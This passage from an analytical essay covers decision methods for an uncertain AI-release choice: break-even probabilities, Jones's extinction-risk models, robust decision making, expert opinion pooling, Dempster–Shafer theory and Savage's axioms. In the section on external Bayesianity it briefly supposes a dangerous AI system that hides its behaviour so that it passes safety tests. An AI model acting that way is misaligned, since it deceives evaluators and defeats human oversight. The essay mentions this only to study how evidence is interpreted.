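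p = (1 − w) × 0.0006 + w × 0.03.

This reaches 0.0067 when w is about 0.21. The cautious team splits its remaining weight equally between A and B, so its figure if C is wrong is 0.00105 instead of 0.0006. Its choice therefore changes when w is about 0.19.

The split between A and B hardly affects the choice. The choice changes when C's weight reaches 22% if A gets all the remaining weight, or 17% if B does. The question in dispute is therefore whether C's weight should be above or below about a fifth. That is easier to argue about than the exact weight, since someone who gives C 30% and someone who gives it 90% would both recommend limited release.

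A person whose weight on C is close to a fifth will find the choice difficult, but by their own estimate they lose little by getting it wrong, because both kinds of release have an expected value of about 33 units at the break-even point.

### Disputed values

The same calculation works for the cost of an accident, which people may dispute just as much. If an accident costs 20,000 units instead of 10,000, the break-even probability between full and limited release falls to 60/18,000, or about 0.0033. The weight on C at which the choice changes falls from about 20% to 9% with the optimistic team's ratio of A to B, and to 8% with the cautious team's.

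Doubling the cost would not change either team's recommendation, but it might change the choice of someone whose view lies between theirs. A colleague who gives C a weight of 15% and otherwise agrees with the optimists would prefer full release at the original cost, valuing it at 50 units and limited release at 35. At the doubled cost, the colleague would prefer limited release, because it is worth 30 units and full release is worth slightly less than nothing. Holding also becomes a serious option, because the accident probability above which it is better than limited release falls to 0.02. The accident probability exceeds 0.02 if C's weight is above about two thirds.

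The developer can also ask what accident cost would make the dispute over weights irrelevant. Even the cautious team would recommend full release if an accident cost less than about 5,300 units.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose losses count. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. A study in September 2023 found that Cruise's taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ones. About a week later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and pushed the person into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. The company's loss was far larger than the harm from the accident, and the safety statistics did little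 to reduce it.

Lehner and Yeo work through a medical case with invented numbers, in which a hospital is considering AI to help radiologists find cancer in scans. A scan read with AI is worth 0.40 units and one read without it is worth 0.18, if only diagnostic accuracy counts. They then add a penalty for blame. If the AI leads a radiologist to miss a cancer she would have found alone, and a review discovers this, the hospital loses a further 30 units. They assume that reviews discover 80% of these misses. With this penalty and some smaller effects included, using the AI is worth only 0.15, less than not using it.

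Using their numbers, the break-even penalty is about 26.5 units, so a hospital that put the penalty at 25 instead of 30 would make the opposite choice, even if it agreed about how accurate the AI is. Patients would be better off with the AI in either case.

### How much extinction risk would growth be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones used a break-even calculation to examine how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for the economic growth that AI might bring.

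In Jones's simpler model, AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries some probability of killing everyone. To weigh the growth against the risk, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption there is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile if six times the yearly extinction risk is less than the 10% gain in consumption. The break-even risk today is therefore 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

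Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At 2%, society should stop at once, but at 1% it should carry on until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that even infinite consumption couldn't raise wellbeing above a certain level.

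In Jones's model, society runs the AI for 40 years if γ is 1. Consumption rises 55-fold, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57%, at a 4% risk of extinction.

His second model has a single extinction risk at the moment society adopts AI. If δ is that risk, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × (welfare with AI) is greater than welfare without AI. The break-even risk is therefore

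δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

Jones calculates it for different values of γ and different benefits from AI. In some versions, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

| What AI provides if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
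| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only a little. Longer lives raise it much more, because a person who is already rich gains little from more consumption but still gains from another year of life.

Giving more weight to the future can also lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future people count for more too.

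With γ at 3 and no medical benefit, the break-even risk is 1.9%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so the choice would depend on which forecast we accept. If AI also halved the death rate, the break-even would be 26.5%. That is above both the 25% forecast by the group most concerned about AI and the 0.1% forecast by the sceptics, so their disagreement wouldn't change the choice. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover extinction by a given date, while Jones's risk comes all at once. Still, whether AI will cure diseases could matter more to the choice than a 250-fold disagreement about the probability of extinction.

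A 25% risk of extinction may still be unacceptable. Jones treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also finds it unappealing that, when γ is 1 or below, his model implies society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. A reader who rejects that result also has reason to reject the high figures in the first column.

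### Testing a plan against many futures

The developer in the example has only a few inputs, so it can calculate each break-even by hand. With a dozen uncertain inputs this becomes impractical, and analysts use a computer instead. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for this called robust decision making. A robust plan works reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any one of them.

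Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method in four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the options and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results statistically for the conditions that separate the runs where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
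4. The decision-makers consider whether a revised plan would avoid those failures at an acceptable cost. If they revise the plan, they test it again.

People can begin the work without agreeing on how likely any future is. They can first find out which conditions would make the plan fail, and then argue about whether those conditions are likely.

RAND applied the method to a water plan in Southern California. In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but hadn't considered climate change. RAND tested the plan to 2030 in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's own performance. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

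Three of the six uncertain inputs accounted for the failures. The plan failed only if three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

RAND then tested revised plans. In one, the agency kept the same early investments but compared supply with demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. This cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and more water stored for dry years. That version failed in 25 cases. Adopting every improvement would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even local people who doubted climate change supported the exercise.

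The plan's failure in 25 of 200 cases doesn't mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing, because nobody had assigned probabilities to the cases. A different selection of cases would have produced a different count. The method is better for finding what would make a plan fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use the method to choose which emergency capabilities to build. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the LessWrong forum, recommends generating tens of thousands of scenarios to test AI policies. Its author had not seen anyone in AI governance do this. One obstacle is that the method needs a model linking each plan to its results, and specialists still dispute how releasing an AI system would lead to an accident.

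### Ways to get the wrong answer

A break-even calculation compares only the listed options. If the developer had considered only full release and holding, the cautious team would have recommended holding, with a value of 0, and missed the 27.4 units it expects from limited release. Another missing option might end the dispute. Suppose extra safeguards would cost 10 units and cut the accident probability under full release by four fifths. Full release with these safeguards would be worth 90 − 2,000p, which is 85.9 units to the optimistic team and 64.7 to the cautious team. Both would prefer it to everything on the original list. The cautious team might reasonably doubt that the safeguards would work so well if forecast C is right, but engineers could investigate that question.

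The options can also differ in how people use the same AI. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, radiologists accept every AI reading, and the hospital is worse off than without the AI. In another, they accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but read all the other scans themselves. This avoids nearly all the harmful errors and benefits both the patients and the hospital.

Jones acknowledges that his first paper has a gap of this kind, because its model doesn't let society delay AI or spend money on making it safer. He added the spending option in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Americans typically value avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 each, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of output a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones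 concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid even some small extinction risks.

Leaving out a forecast can matter as much as leaving out an option. For example, a fourth forecast could cover the case where many copies of the AI system interact in ways that tests on a single copy don't reveal, with an accident probability of 0.1 under full release. If the optimistic team gave this forecast a weight of 5% and scaled down its other weights accordingly, its overall accident probability would rise from 0.00207 to about 0.007. That is just above the break-even of 0.0067, so the team would switch to limited release despite its low weight on C. A related problem, raised in the LessWrong proposal,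 is that several organisations using the same model could all overlook the same danger.

Sometimes an analysis leaves out an assumption that nobody thought to vary. In 2007, the United States Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that helped insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the programme to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 inputs, including the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The two that mattered most were this share and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. RAND found that the programme would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

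Changing one input at a time can mislead the developer, even if the list is complete. The water plan failed only when three things went wrong together, so testing each separately would have made it look safe. The same can happen in the invented example, where the claim that holding is never best depends on limited release being ten times safer than full release. If tests are a poor guide to behaviour, as in forecast C, the restrictions that passed those tests may also work less well than expected. Suppose that under C, limited release only halves the accident probability, from 0.03 to 0.015. The expected values of full and limited release are then as follows, with holding still worth 0.

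| Weights used | Limited release is ten times safer under every forecast | Limited release is only twice as safe under C |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team (C at 5%) | Full 79.3, limited 37.9 | Full 79.3, limited 31.9 |
| Cautious team (C at 40%) | Full −26.3, limited 27.4 | Full −26.3, limited −20.6 |

Starting from the optimistic team's figures, holding becomes the best option when we both raise the weight on C and weaken the restrictions. Raising the weight on C alone favours limited release, and weakening the restrictions alone still favours full release. Someone who finds C persuasive has a reason to make both changes, because both follow from the same doubt about the tests.

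## Combining the experts' weights into one forecast

Since the two teams' dispute over forecast C changes which option is best, the developer could try using a formula to pool their weights into one set. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) points out that people can keep their own opinions and treat the pooled one as a compromise to act on. However, there are several reasonable formulas, and in this example they lead to different choices.

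### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling multiplies the weight each team assigns by that team's share, then adds the results. The shares add up to 1. If the two teams have equal shares, the pooled weight on C is (0.05 + 0.40)/2 = 0.225.

Geometric pooling multiplies the teams' weights instead. With an equal say, the developer multiplies the two weights on each forecast and takes the square root:

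- A: √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.458
- B: √(0.25 × 0.30) = 0.274
- C: √(0.05 × 0.40) = 0.141

These add up to 0.874, so the developer divides each of them by 0.874 to make the total 1. The pooled weight on C is then 0.162. If the teams have unequal shares, the developer raises each team's weight to the power of that team's share before multiplying.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Accident probability | Full release | Limited release |
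|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00207 | 79.3 | 37.9 |
| Cautious team | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01263 | −26.3 | 27.4 |
| Linear pooling | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.00735 | 26.5 | 32.7 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.525 | 0.314 | 0.162 | 0.0055 | 44.6 | 34.5 |

Linear pooling favours limited release and geometric pooling favours full release, although the evidence, the values and the teams' shares are the same. The square root of two numbers' product is below their average when the numbers differ, and it falls further below as their ratio grows. The teams' weights on C differ by a factor of eight, much more than their weights on A or B, so geometric pooling lowers C's weight the most.

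Under linear pooling, limited release is best once the cautious team has more than about 44% of the weight. Under geometric pooling, the team needs about 60%. If the developer thinks the cautious team deserves a weight between those figures, the best decision depends on the choice of formula.

### Reasons to average

Dietrich and List set out a well-known argument for linear pooling that starts from two requirements. The first is that if everyone has the same probabilities, the group should adopt them. The second is that the group's probability for any event should depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. When there are at least three possibilities, only linear pooling meets both requirements.

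The second requirement prevents a kind of manipulation. In Dietrich and List's example, nobody should be able to change a group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. Linear pooling meets this requirement in the invented case, because the developer gets 0.00735 whether it pools the weights and then calculates the accident probability or averages the teams' accident probabilities. Geometric pooling gives 0.0055 if the developer pools the weights on A, B and C, but 0.0051 if it pools the teams' probabilities of "accident" and "no accident" directly, so whoever decides how to divide up the question can influence the answer under this method.

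Linear pooling has to give each person the same share on every question, including those they know little about. If shares differed from one event to another, the pooled probabilities might not add up properly. The developer therefore can't give security engineers more say about B and testing specialists more say about C, though it might want to.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but is not the best way to use the evidence behind them. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, finds that many of the theoretical arguments for and against linear pooling have little bearing on the situations policymakers face, and cautiously recommends it.

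### Reasons to multiply

The main argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose both teams learn the same test result. They could each update their weights by Bayes' rule and then pool them, or they could pool first and update the pooled weights. A formula is called externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer. Geometric pooling, unlike linear pooling, has this property because the new evidence multiplies every team's weights by the same factors, and so multiplies their geometric mean by those factors too.

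For example, suppose the system passes one more test, which it was certain to pass under A or B and had an 86% chance of passing under C. With linear pooling, the accident probability is 0.00661 if the developer pools before updating and 0.00674 if the teams update before pooling. The break-even probability is 0.00667, so updating first changes the recommendation from full to limited release. With geometric pooling, the accident probability is 0.0050 in either order.

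The two linear answers differ because the optimistic team had given the system a 99.3% chance of passing, and the other team 94.4%. Pooling first gives the optimistic team slightly more weight because it predicted the result better, while pooling afterwards keeps the weights equal. The difference here is small, but Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls when a group learns information could use that timing to steer the group's opinion.

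This is a good argument when people agree on what the evidence means. External Bayesianity assumes that both teams give the same probability of the test result under each forecast, and disagree only about the forecasts. But people often also dispute what an AI system's test result means. If one team thinks a dangerous system would probably fail the test and the other thinks it would hide its behaviour and pass, they will update by different factors, and external Bayesianity doesn't apply.

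Other formulas besides geometric pooling have this property. Dietrich and List describe some in which each expert's weight depends on the full set of opinions, and they admit that the extra conditions needed to single out the standard version are technical and not very compelling.

Geometric pooling is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the optimistic team lowered its weight on C from 5% to one in a million and moved the difference to A, linear pooling would reduce C's weight from 0.225 to 0.2, while geometric pooling would reduce it from 0.162 to less than 0.001. A weight of exactly zero would remove C altogether, whatever the cautious team thought. This is a serious drawback here because geometric pooling gives a near-veto to a forecaster who assigns a very small probability, and ordinary scoring barely penalises forecasters for getting such probabilities wrong.

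### When the experts know different things

So far both teams have had the same test results. If they had separate evidence, averaging could understate what they jointly know. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start with a low probability that greenhouse gases will pass some threshold, then find private evidence that raises it to 0.9. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9, which no average of their opinions can reach.

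For such cases they recommend multiplicative pooling, in which the developer multiplies the experts' probabilities without taking roots, then corrects for the starting probabilities that all the experts shared. Without this correction, the formula would count the shared starting probabilities once for every expert. For two teams, the developer divides each product by the shared starting probability.

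If both teams started with equal weights on A, B and C and reached their present weights through separate evidence, multiplicative pooling would reduce C's weight to 0.066 and give an accident probability of 0.0025, which favours full release. If they had instead started with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, pooling the same present weights would give C a weight of 0.25 and raise the accident probability to 0.0082, which favours limited release. C's weight is higher in the second case because the cautious team's evidence has quadrupled its weight on C, while the optimistic team's has only halved it. The developer would therefore need to know each team's starting weights, which few experts could state.

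Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example in which even unanimous experts mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's. An observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Suppose 5% of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball knows the total is even only if the other person also drew white, and so answers 5%. If both answer 5%, any weighted average of their answers is 5%. But the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

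If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion themselves. The developer should therefore let its teams exchange evidence before it pools their weights. It should be more careful about pressing them to agree. Roussos cites the criticism that people in group discussions often move towards the supposedly leading expert instead of the best argument. The teams could share everything they know and still write down their final weights separately.

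### Giving better forecasters more say

Giving every team equal weight is hard to defend if one is clearly better at judging uncertain quantities. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the Classical Model to measure this skill. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) describes the method. Experts answer the real questions along with about ten test questions from their own field, whose true answers become known afterwards. They give each answer as a range, stating values that they think the true answer has a given chance of falling below.

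The method scores each expert's ranges on what Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is a form of calibration, and the method tests the hypothesis that the expert is accurate. If an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth, and only four contain it, the hypothesis looks very doubtful, because an accurate expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight in a linear pool.

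There is reasonable evidence that performance weighting helps. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examine 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them. Overall, performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies.

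That last figure is too favorable, because researchers used the same test questions to set the experts' shares and to measure the results. A fairer comparison would use the answers to the real questions, but those seldom become known. Researchers can instead set the shares on some of the test questions and check them on the rest, although with only ten questions, both groups are small.

The developer's main obstacle is finding suitable questions. It could ask the teams how many users got round the safeguards on its last system in the first month after release, which would test knowledge that matters for forecast B. It could also ask how closely failure rates in tests had matched those in use, which is closer to the dispute about C. But both questions concern frequent, minor failures, and a team that predicts these well may not predict severe accidents well.

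A few marginally relevant questions could still determine the decision. If the test moved the teams' shares from 50:50 to 60:40 in favour of the optimists, linear pooling would give an accident probability of 0.0063, and full release would be the recommended option.

### Problems with averaging an ensemble

The developer could also weight each forecast by how well it scores on past events, as hurricane forecasters do, instead of using the teams' opinions. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* raises several objections to this method besides the shortage of past storms to score against.

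The weights depend on the scoring rule. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's website lists more than 50 rules and other techniques for judging probability forecasts, and *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* reports that companies in the hurricane market use different rules, which can support different results. Suppose developers had released 100 systems like the one in the example and one had caused a severe accident. The log score and the Brier score would both rank forecast B first. The log score would rank C a close second and A far behind, because A had given the accident a probability of only 0.0001. The Brier score would rank A second and C last, because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities when an accident happens and penalises C's 3% a little for each system that doesn't cause one.

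Choosing between scoring rules partly means deciding which errors are worse, so the person responsible for the decision ought to do it, but few such people know enough about scoring rules. Roussos argues that every pooling method relies on a value judgement of this kind, hidden in the choice of scoring rule. Choosing between rules also means choosing between experts who disagree about them, which is the problem the developer was trying to solve.

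Equal weights would avoid the scoring rules, but forecasts are rarely independent, so an idea would count for more if people had written more versions of it. In the hurricane ensemble, 12 of the 13 forecasts come from combining a few basic choices. Equal weights on A, B and C give an accident probability of 0.0107, which favours limited release. Adding two near-copies of A, with the same accident probability as A, would lower the combined figure to 0.0065 and favour full release, although nobody had learned anything new about the system.

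Averaging also discards the spread of opinion. Two teams that agreed on an accident probability of 0.00735 would produce the same average and expected values as the optimistic and cautious teams. But the actual disagreement is some evidence of how little anyone knows. Some hurricane insurers seem to recognise this, because they multiply the average probability by a factor greater than 1 before using it. According to *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, they have no principled way of choosing the factor, and the managers who set it are often far removed from the forecasting. The paper concludes that averages are a reliable guide only when the uncertainty is small, there is enough data for scoring, and different scoring rules give similar results. None of these conditions holds for forecasts A, B and C.

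### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts would rather not ask experts for a single probability. Lohn makes this case in a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and recommends Dempster–Shafer theory, which uses separate measures of the evidence for and against a claim.

Suppose three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the belief in a star is the share of the evidence that supports it, which is 1/6. The plausibility of a star is the share that isn't against it, which is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars. The difference between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. Lohn writes such an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1, which here are 1/6 for the evidence for a star, 2/6 for the evidence against it, and 3/6 for ignorance.

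His main example has two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Suppose neither admits any ignorance, so that the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against. Lohn multiplies their opinions together:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. If the experts had assigned their remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, both rules would give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

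| What the experts' remaining confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The wide range of answers supports Lohn's view that we should ask experts which of these they mean. But it also shows that an analyst can get very different results from the same two opinions, which Lohn acknowledges is an important shortcoming.

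Dempster's rule combines forecasts of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. This happens because, when the experts assign no weight to ignorance, the rule is the same as multiplicative pooling from a starting probability of 50%. Measured against 50%, both experts have found evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, and two independent pieces of such evidence are stronger than one. If both had started at 1%, each would have found strong evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and the combined probability would be about 81%. Experts differ widely on the starting point for AI catastrophe, so the 4.2% has little meaning until someone gives good reasons for starting at 50%.

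Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but AI experts mostly read the same papers and study the same test results. If ten experts read one report and each concluded that the risk was 20%, Dempster's rule would treat their judgements as ten separate pieces of evidence and reduce the probability to about one in a million. Lohn recommends geometric pooling, which he calls logarithmic pooling, for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

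Lohn also mentions that combining evidence can lead to paradoxes, and cites a 1986 article by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known counterexample, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything except the tumour as conflict, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Yager's rule would more sensibly give the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and treat almost all the rest as ignorance. Geometric pooling leads to the same false certainty as Dempster's rule, because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero.

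External Bayesianity means that pooling the experts' forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Lohn's brief mistakenly describes it as meaning that the order in which experts combine their opinions doesn't matter. That wouldn't be a reason to prefer geometric pooling, because ordinary averaging also passes the test he describes. Suppose three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%. If the first two each average with the third, they get 35% and 40%, and the average of those is 37.5%. If the first two average with each other, they get 15%, and averaging that with 60% also gives 37.5%.

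The brief's method for turning the three numbers back into a probability is also doubtful. It divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance. Someone who assigns 0.001 to evidence for, 0.003 to evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance therefore gets a probability of 0.25. The formula assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence, which is bold when someone knows only 0.4% of what matters. Lohn describes the method as equivalent to treating the unknown part as fifty-fifty, but an equal split would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5.

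This affects the brief's suggestion that the sceptical and concerned groups of forecasters might have the same belief in extinction and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think is unknown. Lohn finds numbers that fit this suggestion and, with his formula, give the probabilities the two groups reported, 0.1% and 25%. With an equal split, the same numbers would give about 25% and 50%.

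Asking for the evidence on each side is still worthwhile. A team might report 5% support for forecast C, 10% against it and 85% ignorance. The belief in C would then be 0.05 and its plausibility 0.90, and the critical weight of about a fifth is well inside that range. This is a more honest description than a single weight, but the developer can't calculate one expected value from it, so it needs another way to choose.

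### Agreement for opposite reasons

The developer could try to avoid pooling by looking for an option that everyone supports. This relies on what economists call the Pareto principle: if every member of a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. Mongin argues that the principle isn't compelling when people have conflicting reasons for the same preference, which he calls spurious unanimity.

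Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a richer and rapidly modernising neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. One group expects it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and looks forward to that. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra trade. Each group would reject the bridge if it accepted the other's prediction. Mongin concludes that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. The agreement isn't a reason to refuse either, since the organisation still has to find out what the bridge would do.

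The same thing could happen on the developer's board. Suppose the safety director accepts the optimistic team's accident probability but thinks an accident would cost 30,000 units, while the finance director accepts the cautious team's probability but puts the cost at 5,000.

| | Accident probability | Cost of an accident | Full release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety director | 0.00207 | 30,000 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
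| Finance director | 0.01263 | 5,000 | 36.9 | 33.7 |
| Average of their inputs | 0.00735 | 17,500 | −28.6 | 27.1 |

Both directors vote for full release. Yet if we average their probabilities and their costs, limited release is better by more than 55 units. If each director is right where they are the more pessimistic of the two, full release is worth −279 units. A record of the votes would show a unanimous board, so the developer should also record the probabilities and costs behind the votes.

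This conflict between the votes and the averages is an instance of a general result. Mongin describes a theorem about groups in which every member, and the group itself, must choose by expected value. If the group must also follow every unanimous preference, then under fairly mild conditions it has to adopt one member's probabilities or one member's values entirely. The proof depends on cases of spurious unanimity. Once we exclude them, the group can combine its members' opinions without a dictator. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also traces similar impossibility results for choices under ambiguity to spurious unanimity.

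Economists disagree about when a group must follow its members' unanimous preferences. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require this only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. They show that the group's probabilities and values must then each be a weighted combination of its members'. This is another argument for linear pooling. However, *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information, as in Mongin's urn.

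*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a looser test, in which unanimity counts if everyone could share a single belief that would justify each person's preference. The two directors' agreement passes, since both would choose full release if they believed the accident probability was 0.002. The test seems too lenient for the developer's purposes, because a probability that would justify both preferences isn't necessarily likely to be true. The finance director thinks the real figure is six times higher.

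The two original teams both prefer limited release to holding, and their agreement doesn't have this problem. They accept the same values, and no weights on A, B and C would reverse their preference.

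## Whether to maximise expected value with a disputed number

If the developer averages its two teams' weights, it gets an accident probability of 0.00735, and limited release has the highest expected value. It could act on that number exactly as a casino acts on the odds at roulette. Many decision theorists think this is the only consistent way to choose, however weak the evidence behind the number. Others think a number based on weak evidence shouldn't decide the matter by itself.

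### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage didn't assume that people have probabilities in their heads. He began with their choices and listed conditions, called axioms, that he thought any consistent set of choices should meet. In plain words, the main ones are:

- A person can compare any two options, and someone who prefers full release to limited release, and limited release to holding, also prefers full release to holding.
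- If two options have the same result in some circumstances, what that result is makes no difference to which option is better. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How good an outcome is doesn't depend on the circumstances that bring it about.
- Someone who would rather bet on one event than another would do so whatever the prize.

The remaining axioms are more technical and mostly make sure there are enough events to fix each probability exactly. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and a single value to each outcome, then picked the option with the highest expected value.

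The sure-thing principle matters most in this dispute. Suppose the developer is comparing two safeguards that perform differently only when users try to get round them. The outcome is the same with either safeguard when nobody tries, so it seems reasonable to ignore that case when choosing between them.

None of the axioms involves evidence, so the theorem covers forecast C as well as dice. The theorem also strengthens the point that every choice implies a range for some probability. If a developer made many consistent choices at different stakes, an observer could narrow the range to a single number, even if the developer declined to state a probability.

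### The sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that people whose betting prices break the rules of probability can lose money for certain. Suppose a third team would pay 40 units for a ticket worth 100 if forecast A is right, 30 for the same ticket on B, and 40 for one on C. These prices imply weights that add up to 1.1 rather than 1. If the team buys all three tickets, it pays 110 units and gets back 100, because exactly one forecast is right. It loses 10 units whichever one that is.

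The argument is sound if people would buy or sell a ticket at the same price, but someone who is unsure which of the developer's teams is right might buy only at the lower team's price and sell only at the higher team's. They would pay up to 30 for the ticket on A, 25 for B and 5 for C, and would sell for at least 70, 30 and 40. Buying all three tickets would cost them at most 60 and return 100, while selling all three would bring in at least 140 and require them to pay out 100. Nobody could therefore use these prices to guarantee them a loss, even though they have no single weight for any forecast.

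Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tries to close this gap with two bets on an event such as rain tomorrow. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second reverses these payoffs. A person knows about both bets in advance and is offered one right after the other, without learning anything new about the weather. Taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is a mistake.

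People with one exact probability never make this mistake, because the first bet is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, the second is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But suppose someone will only say that the probability is between 10% and 80%. The first bet has an expected value of −$5 at 80%, and the second has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10%, so a person who judges each bet separately by its worst case will refuse both.

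Elga considers several ways out for this person:

- They could bet as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range. But then they have exact betting odds, which are as hard to justify as an exact probability.
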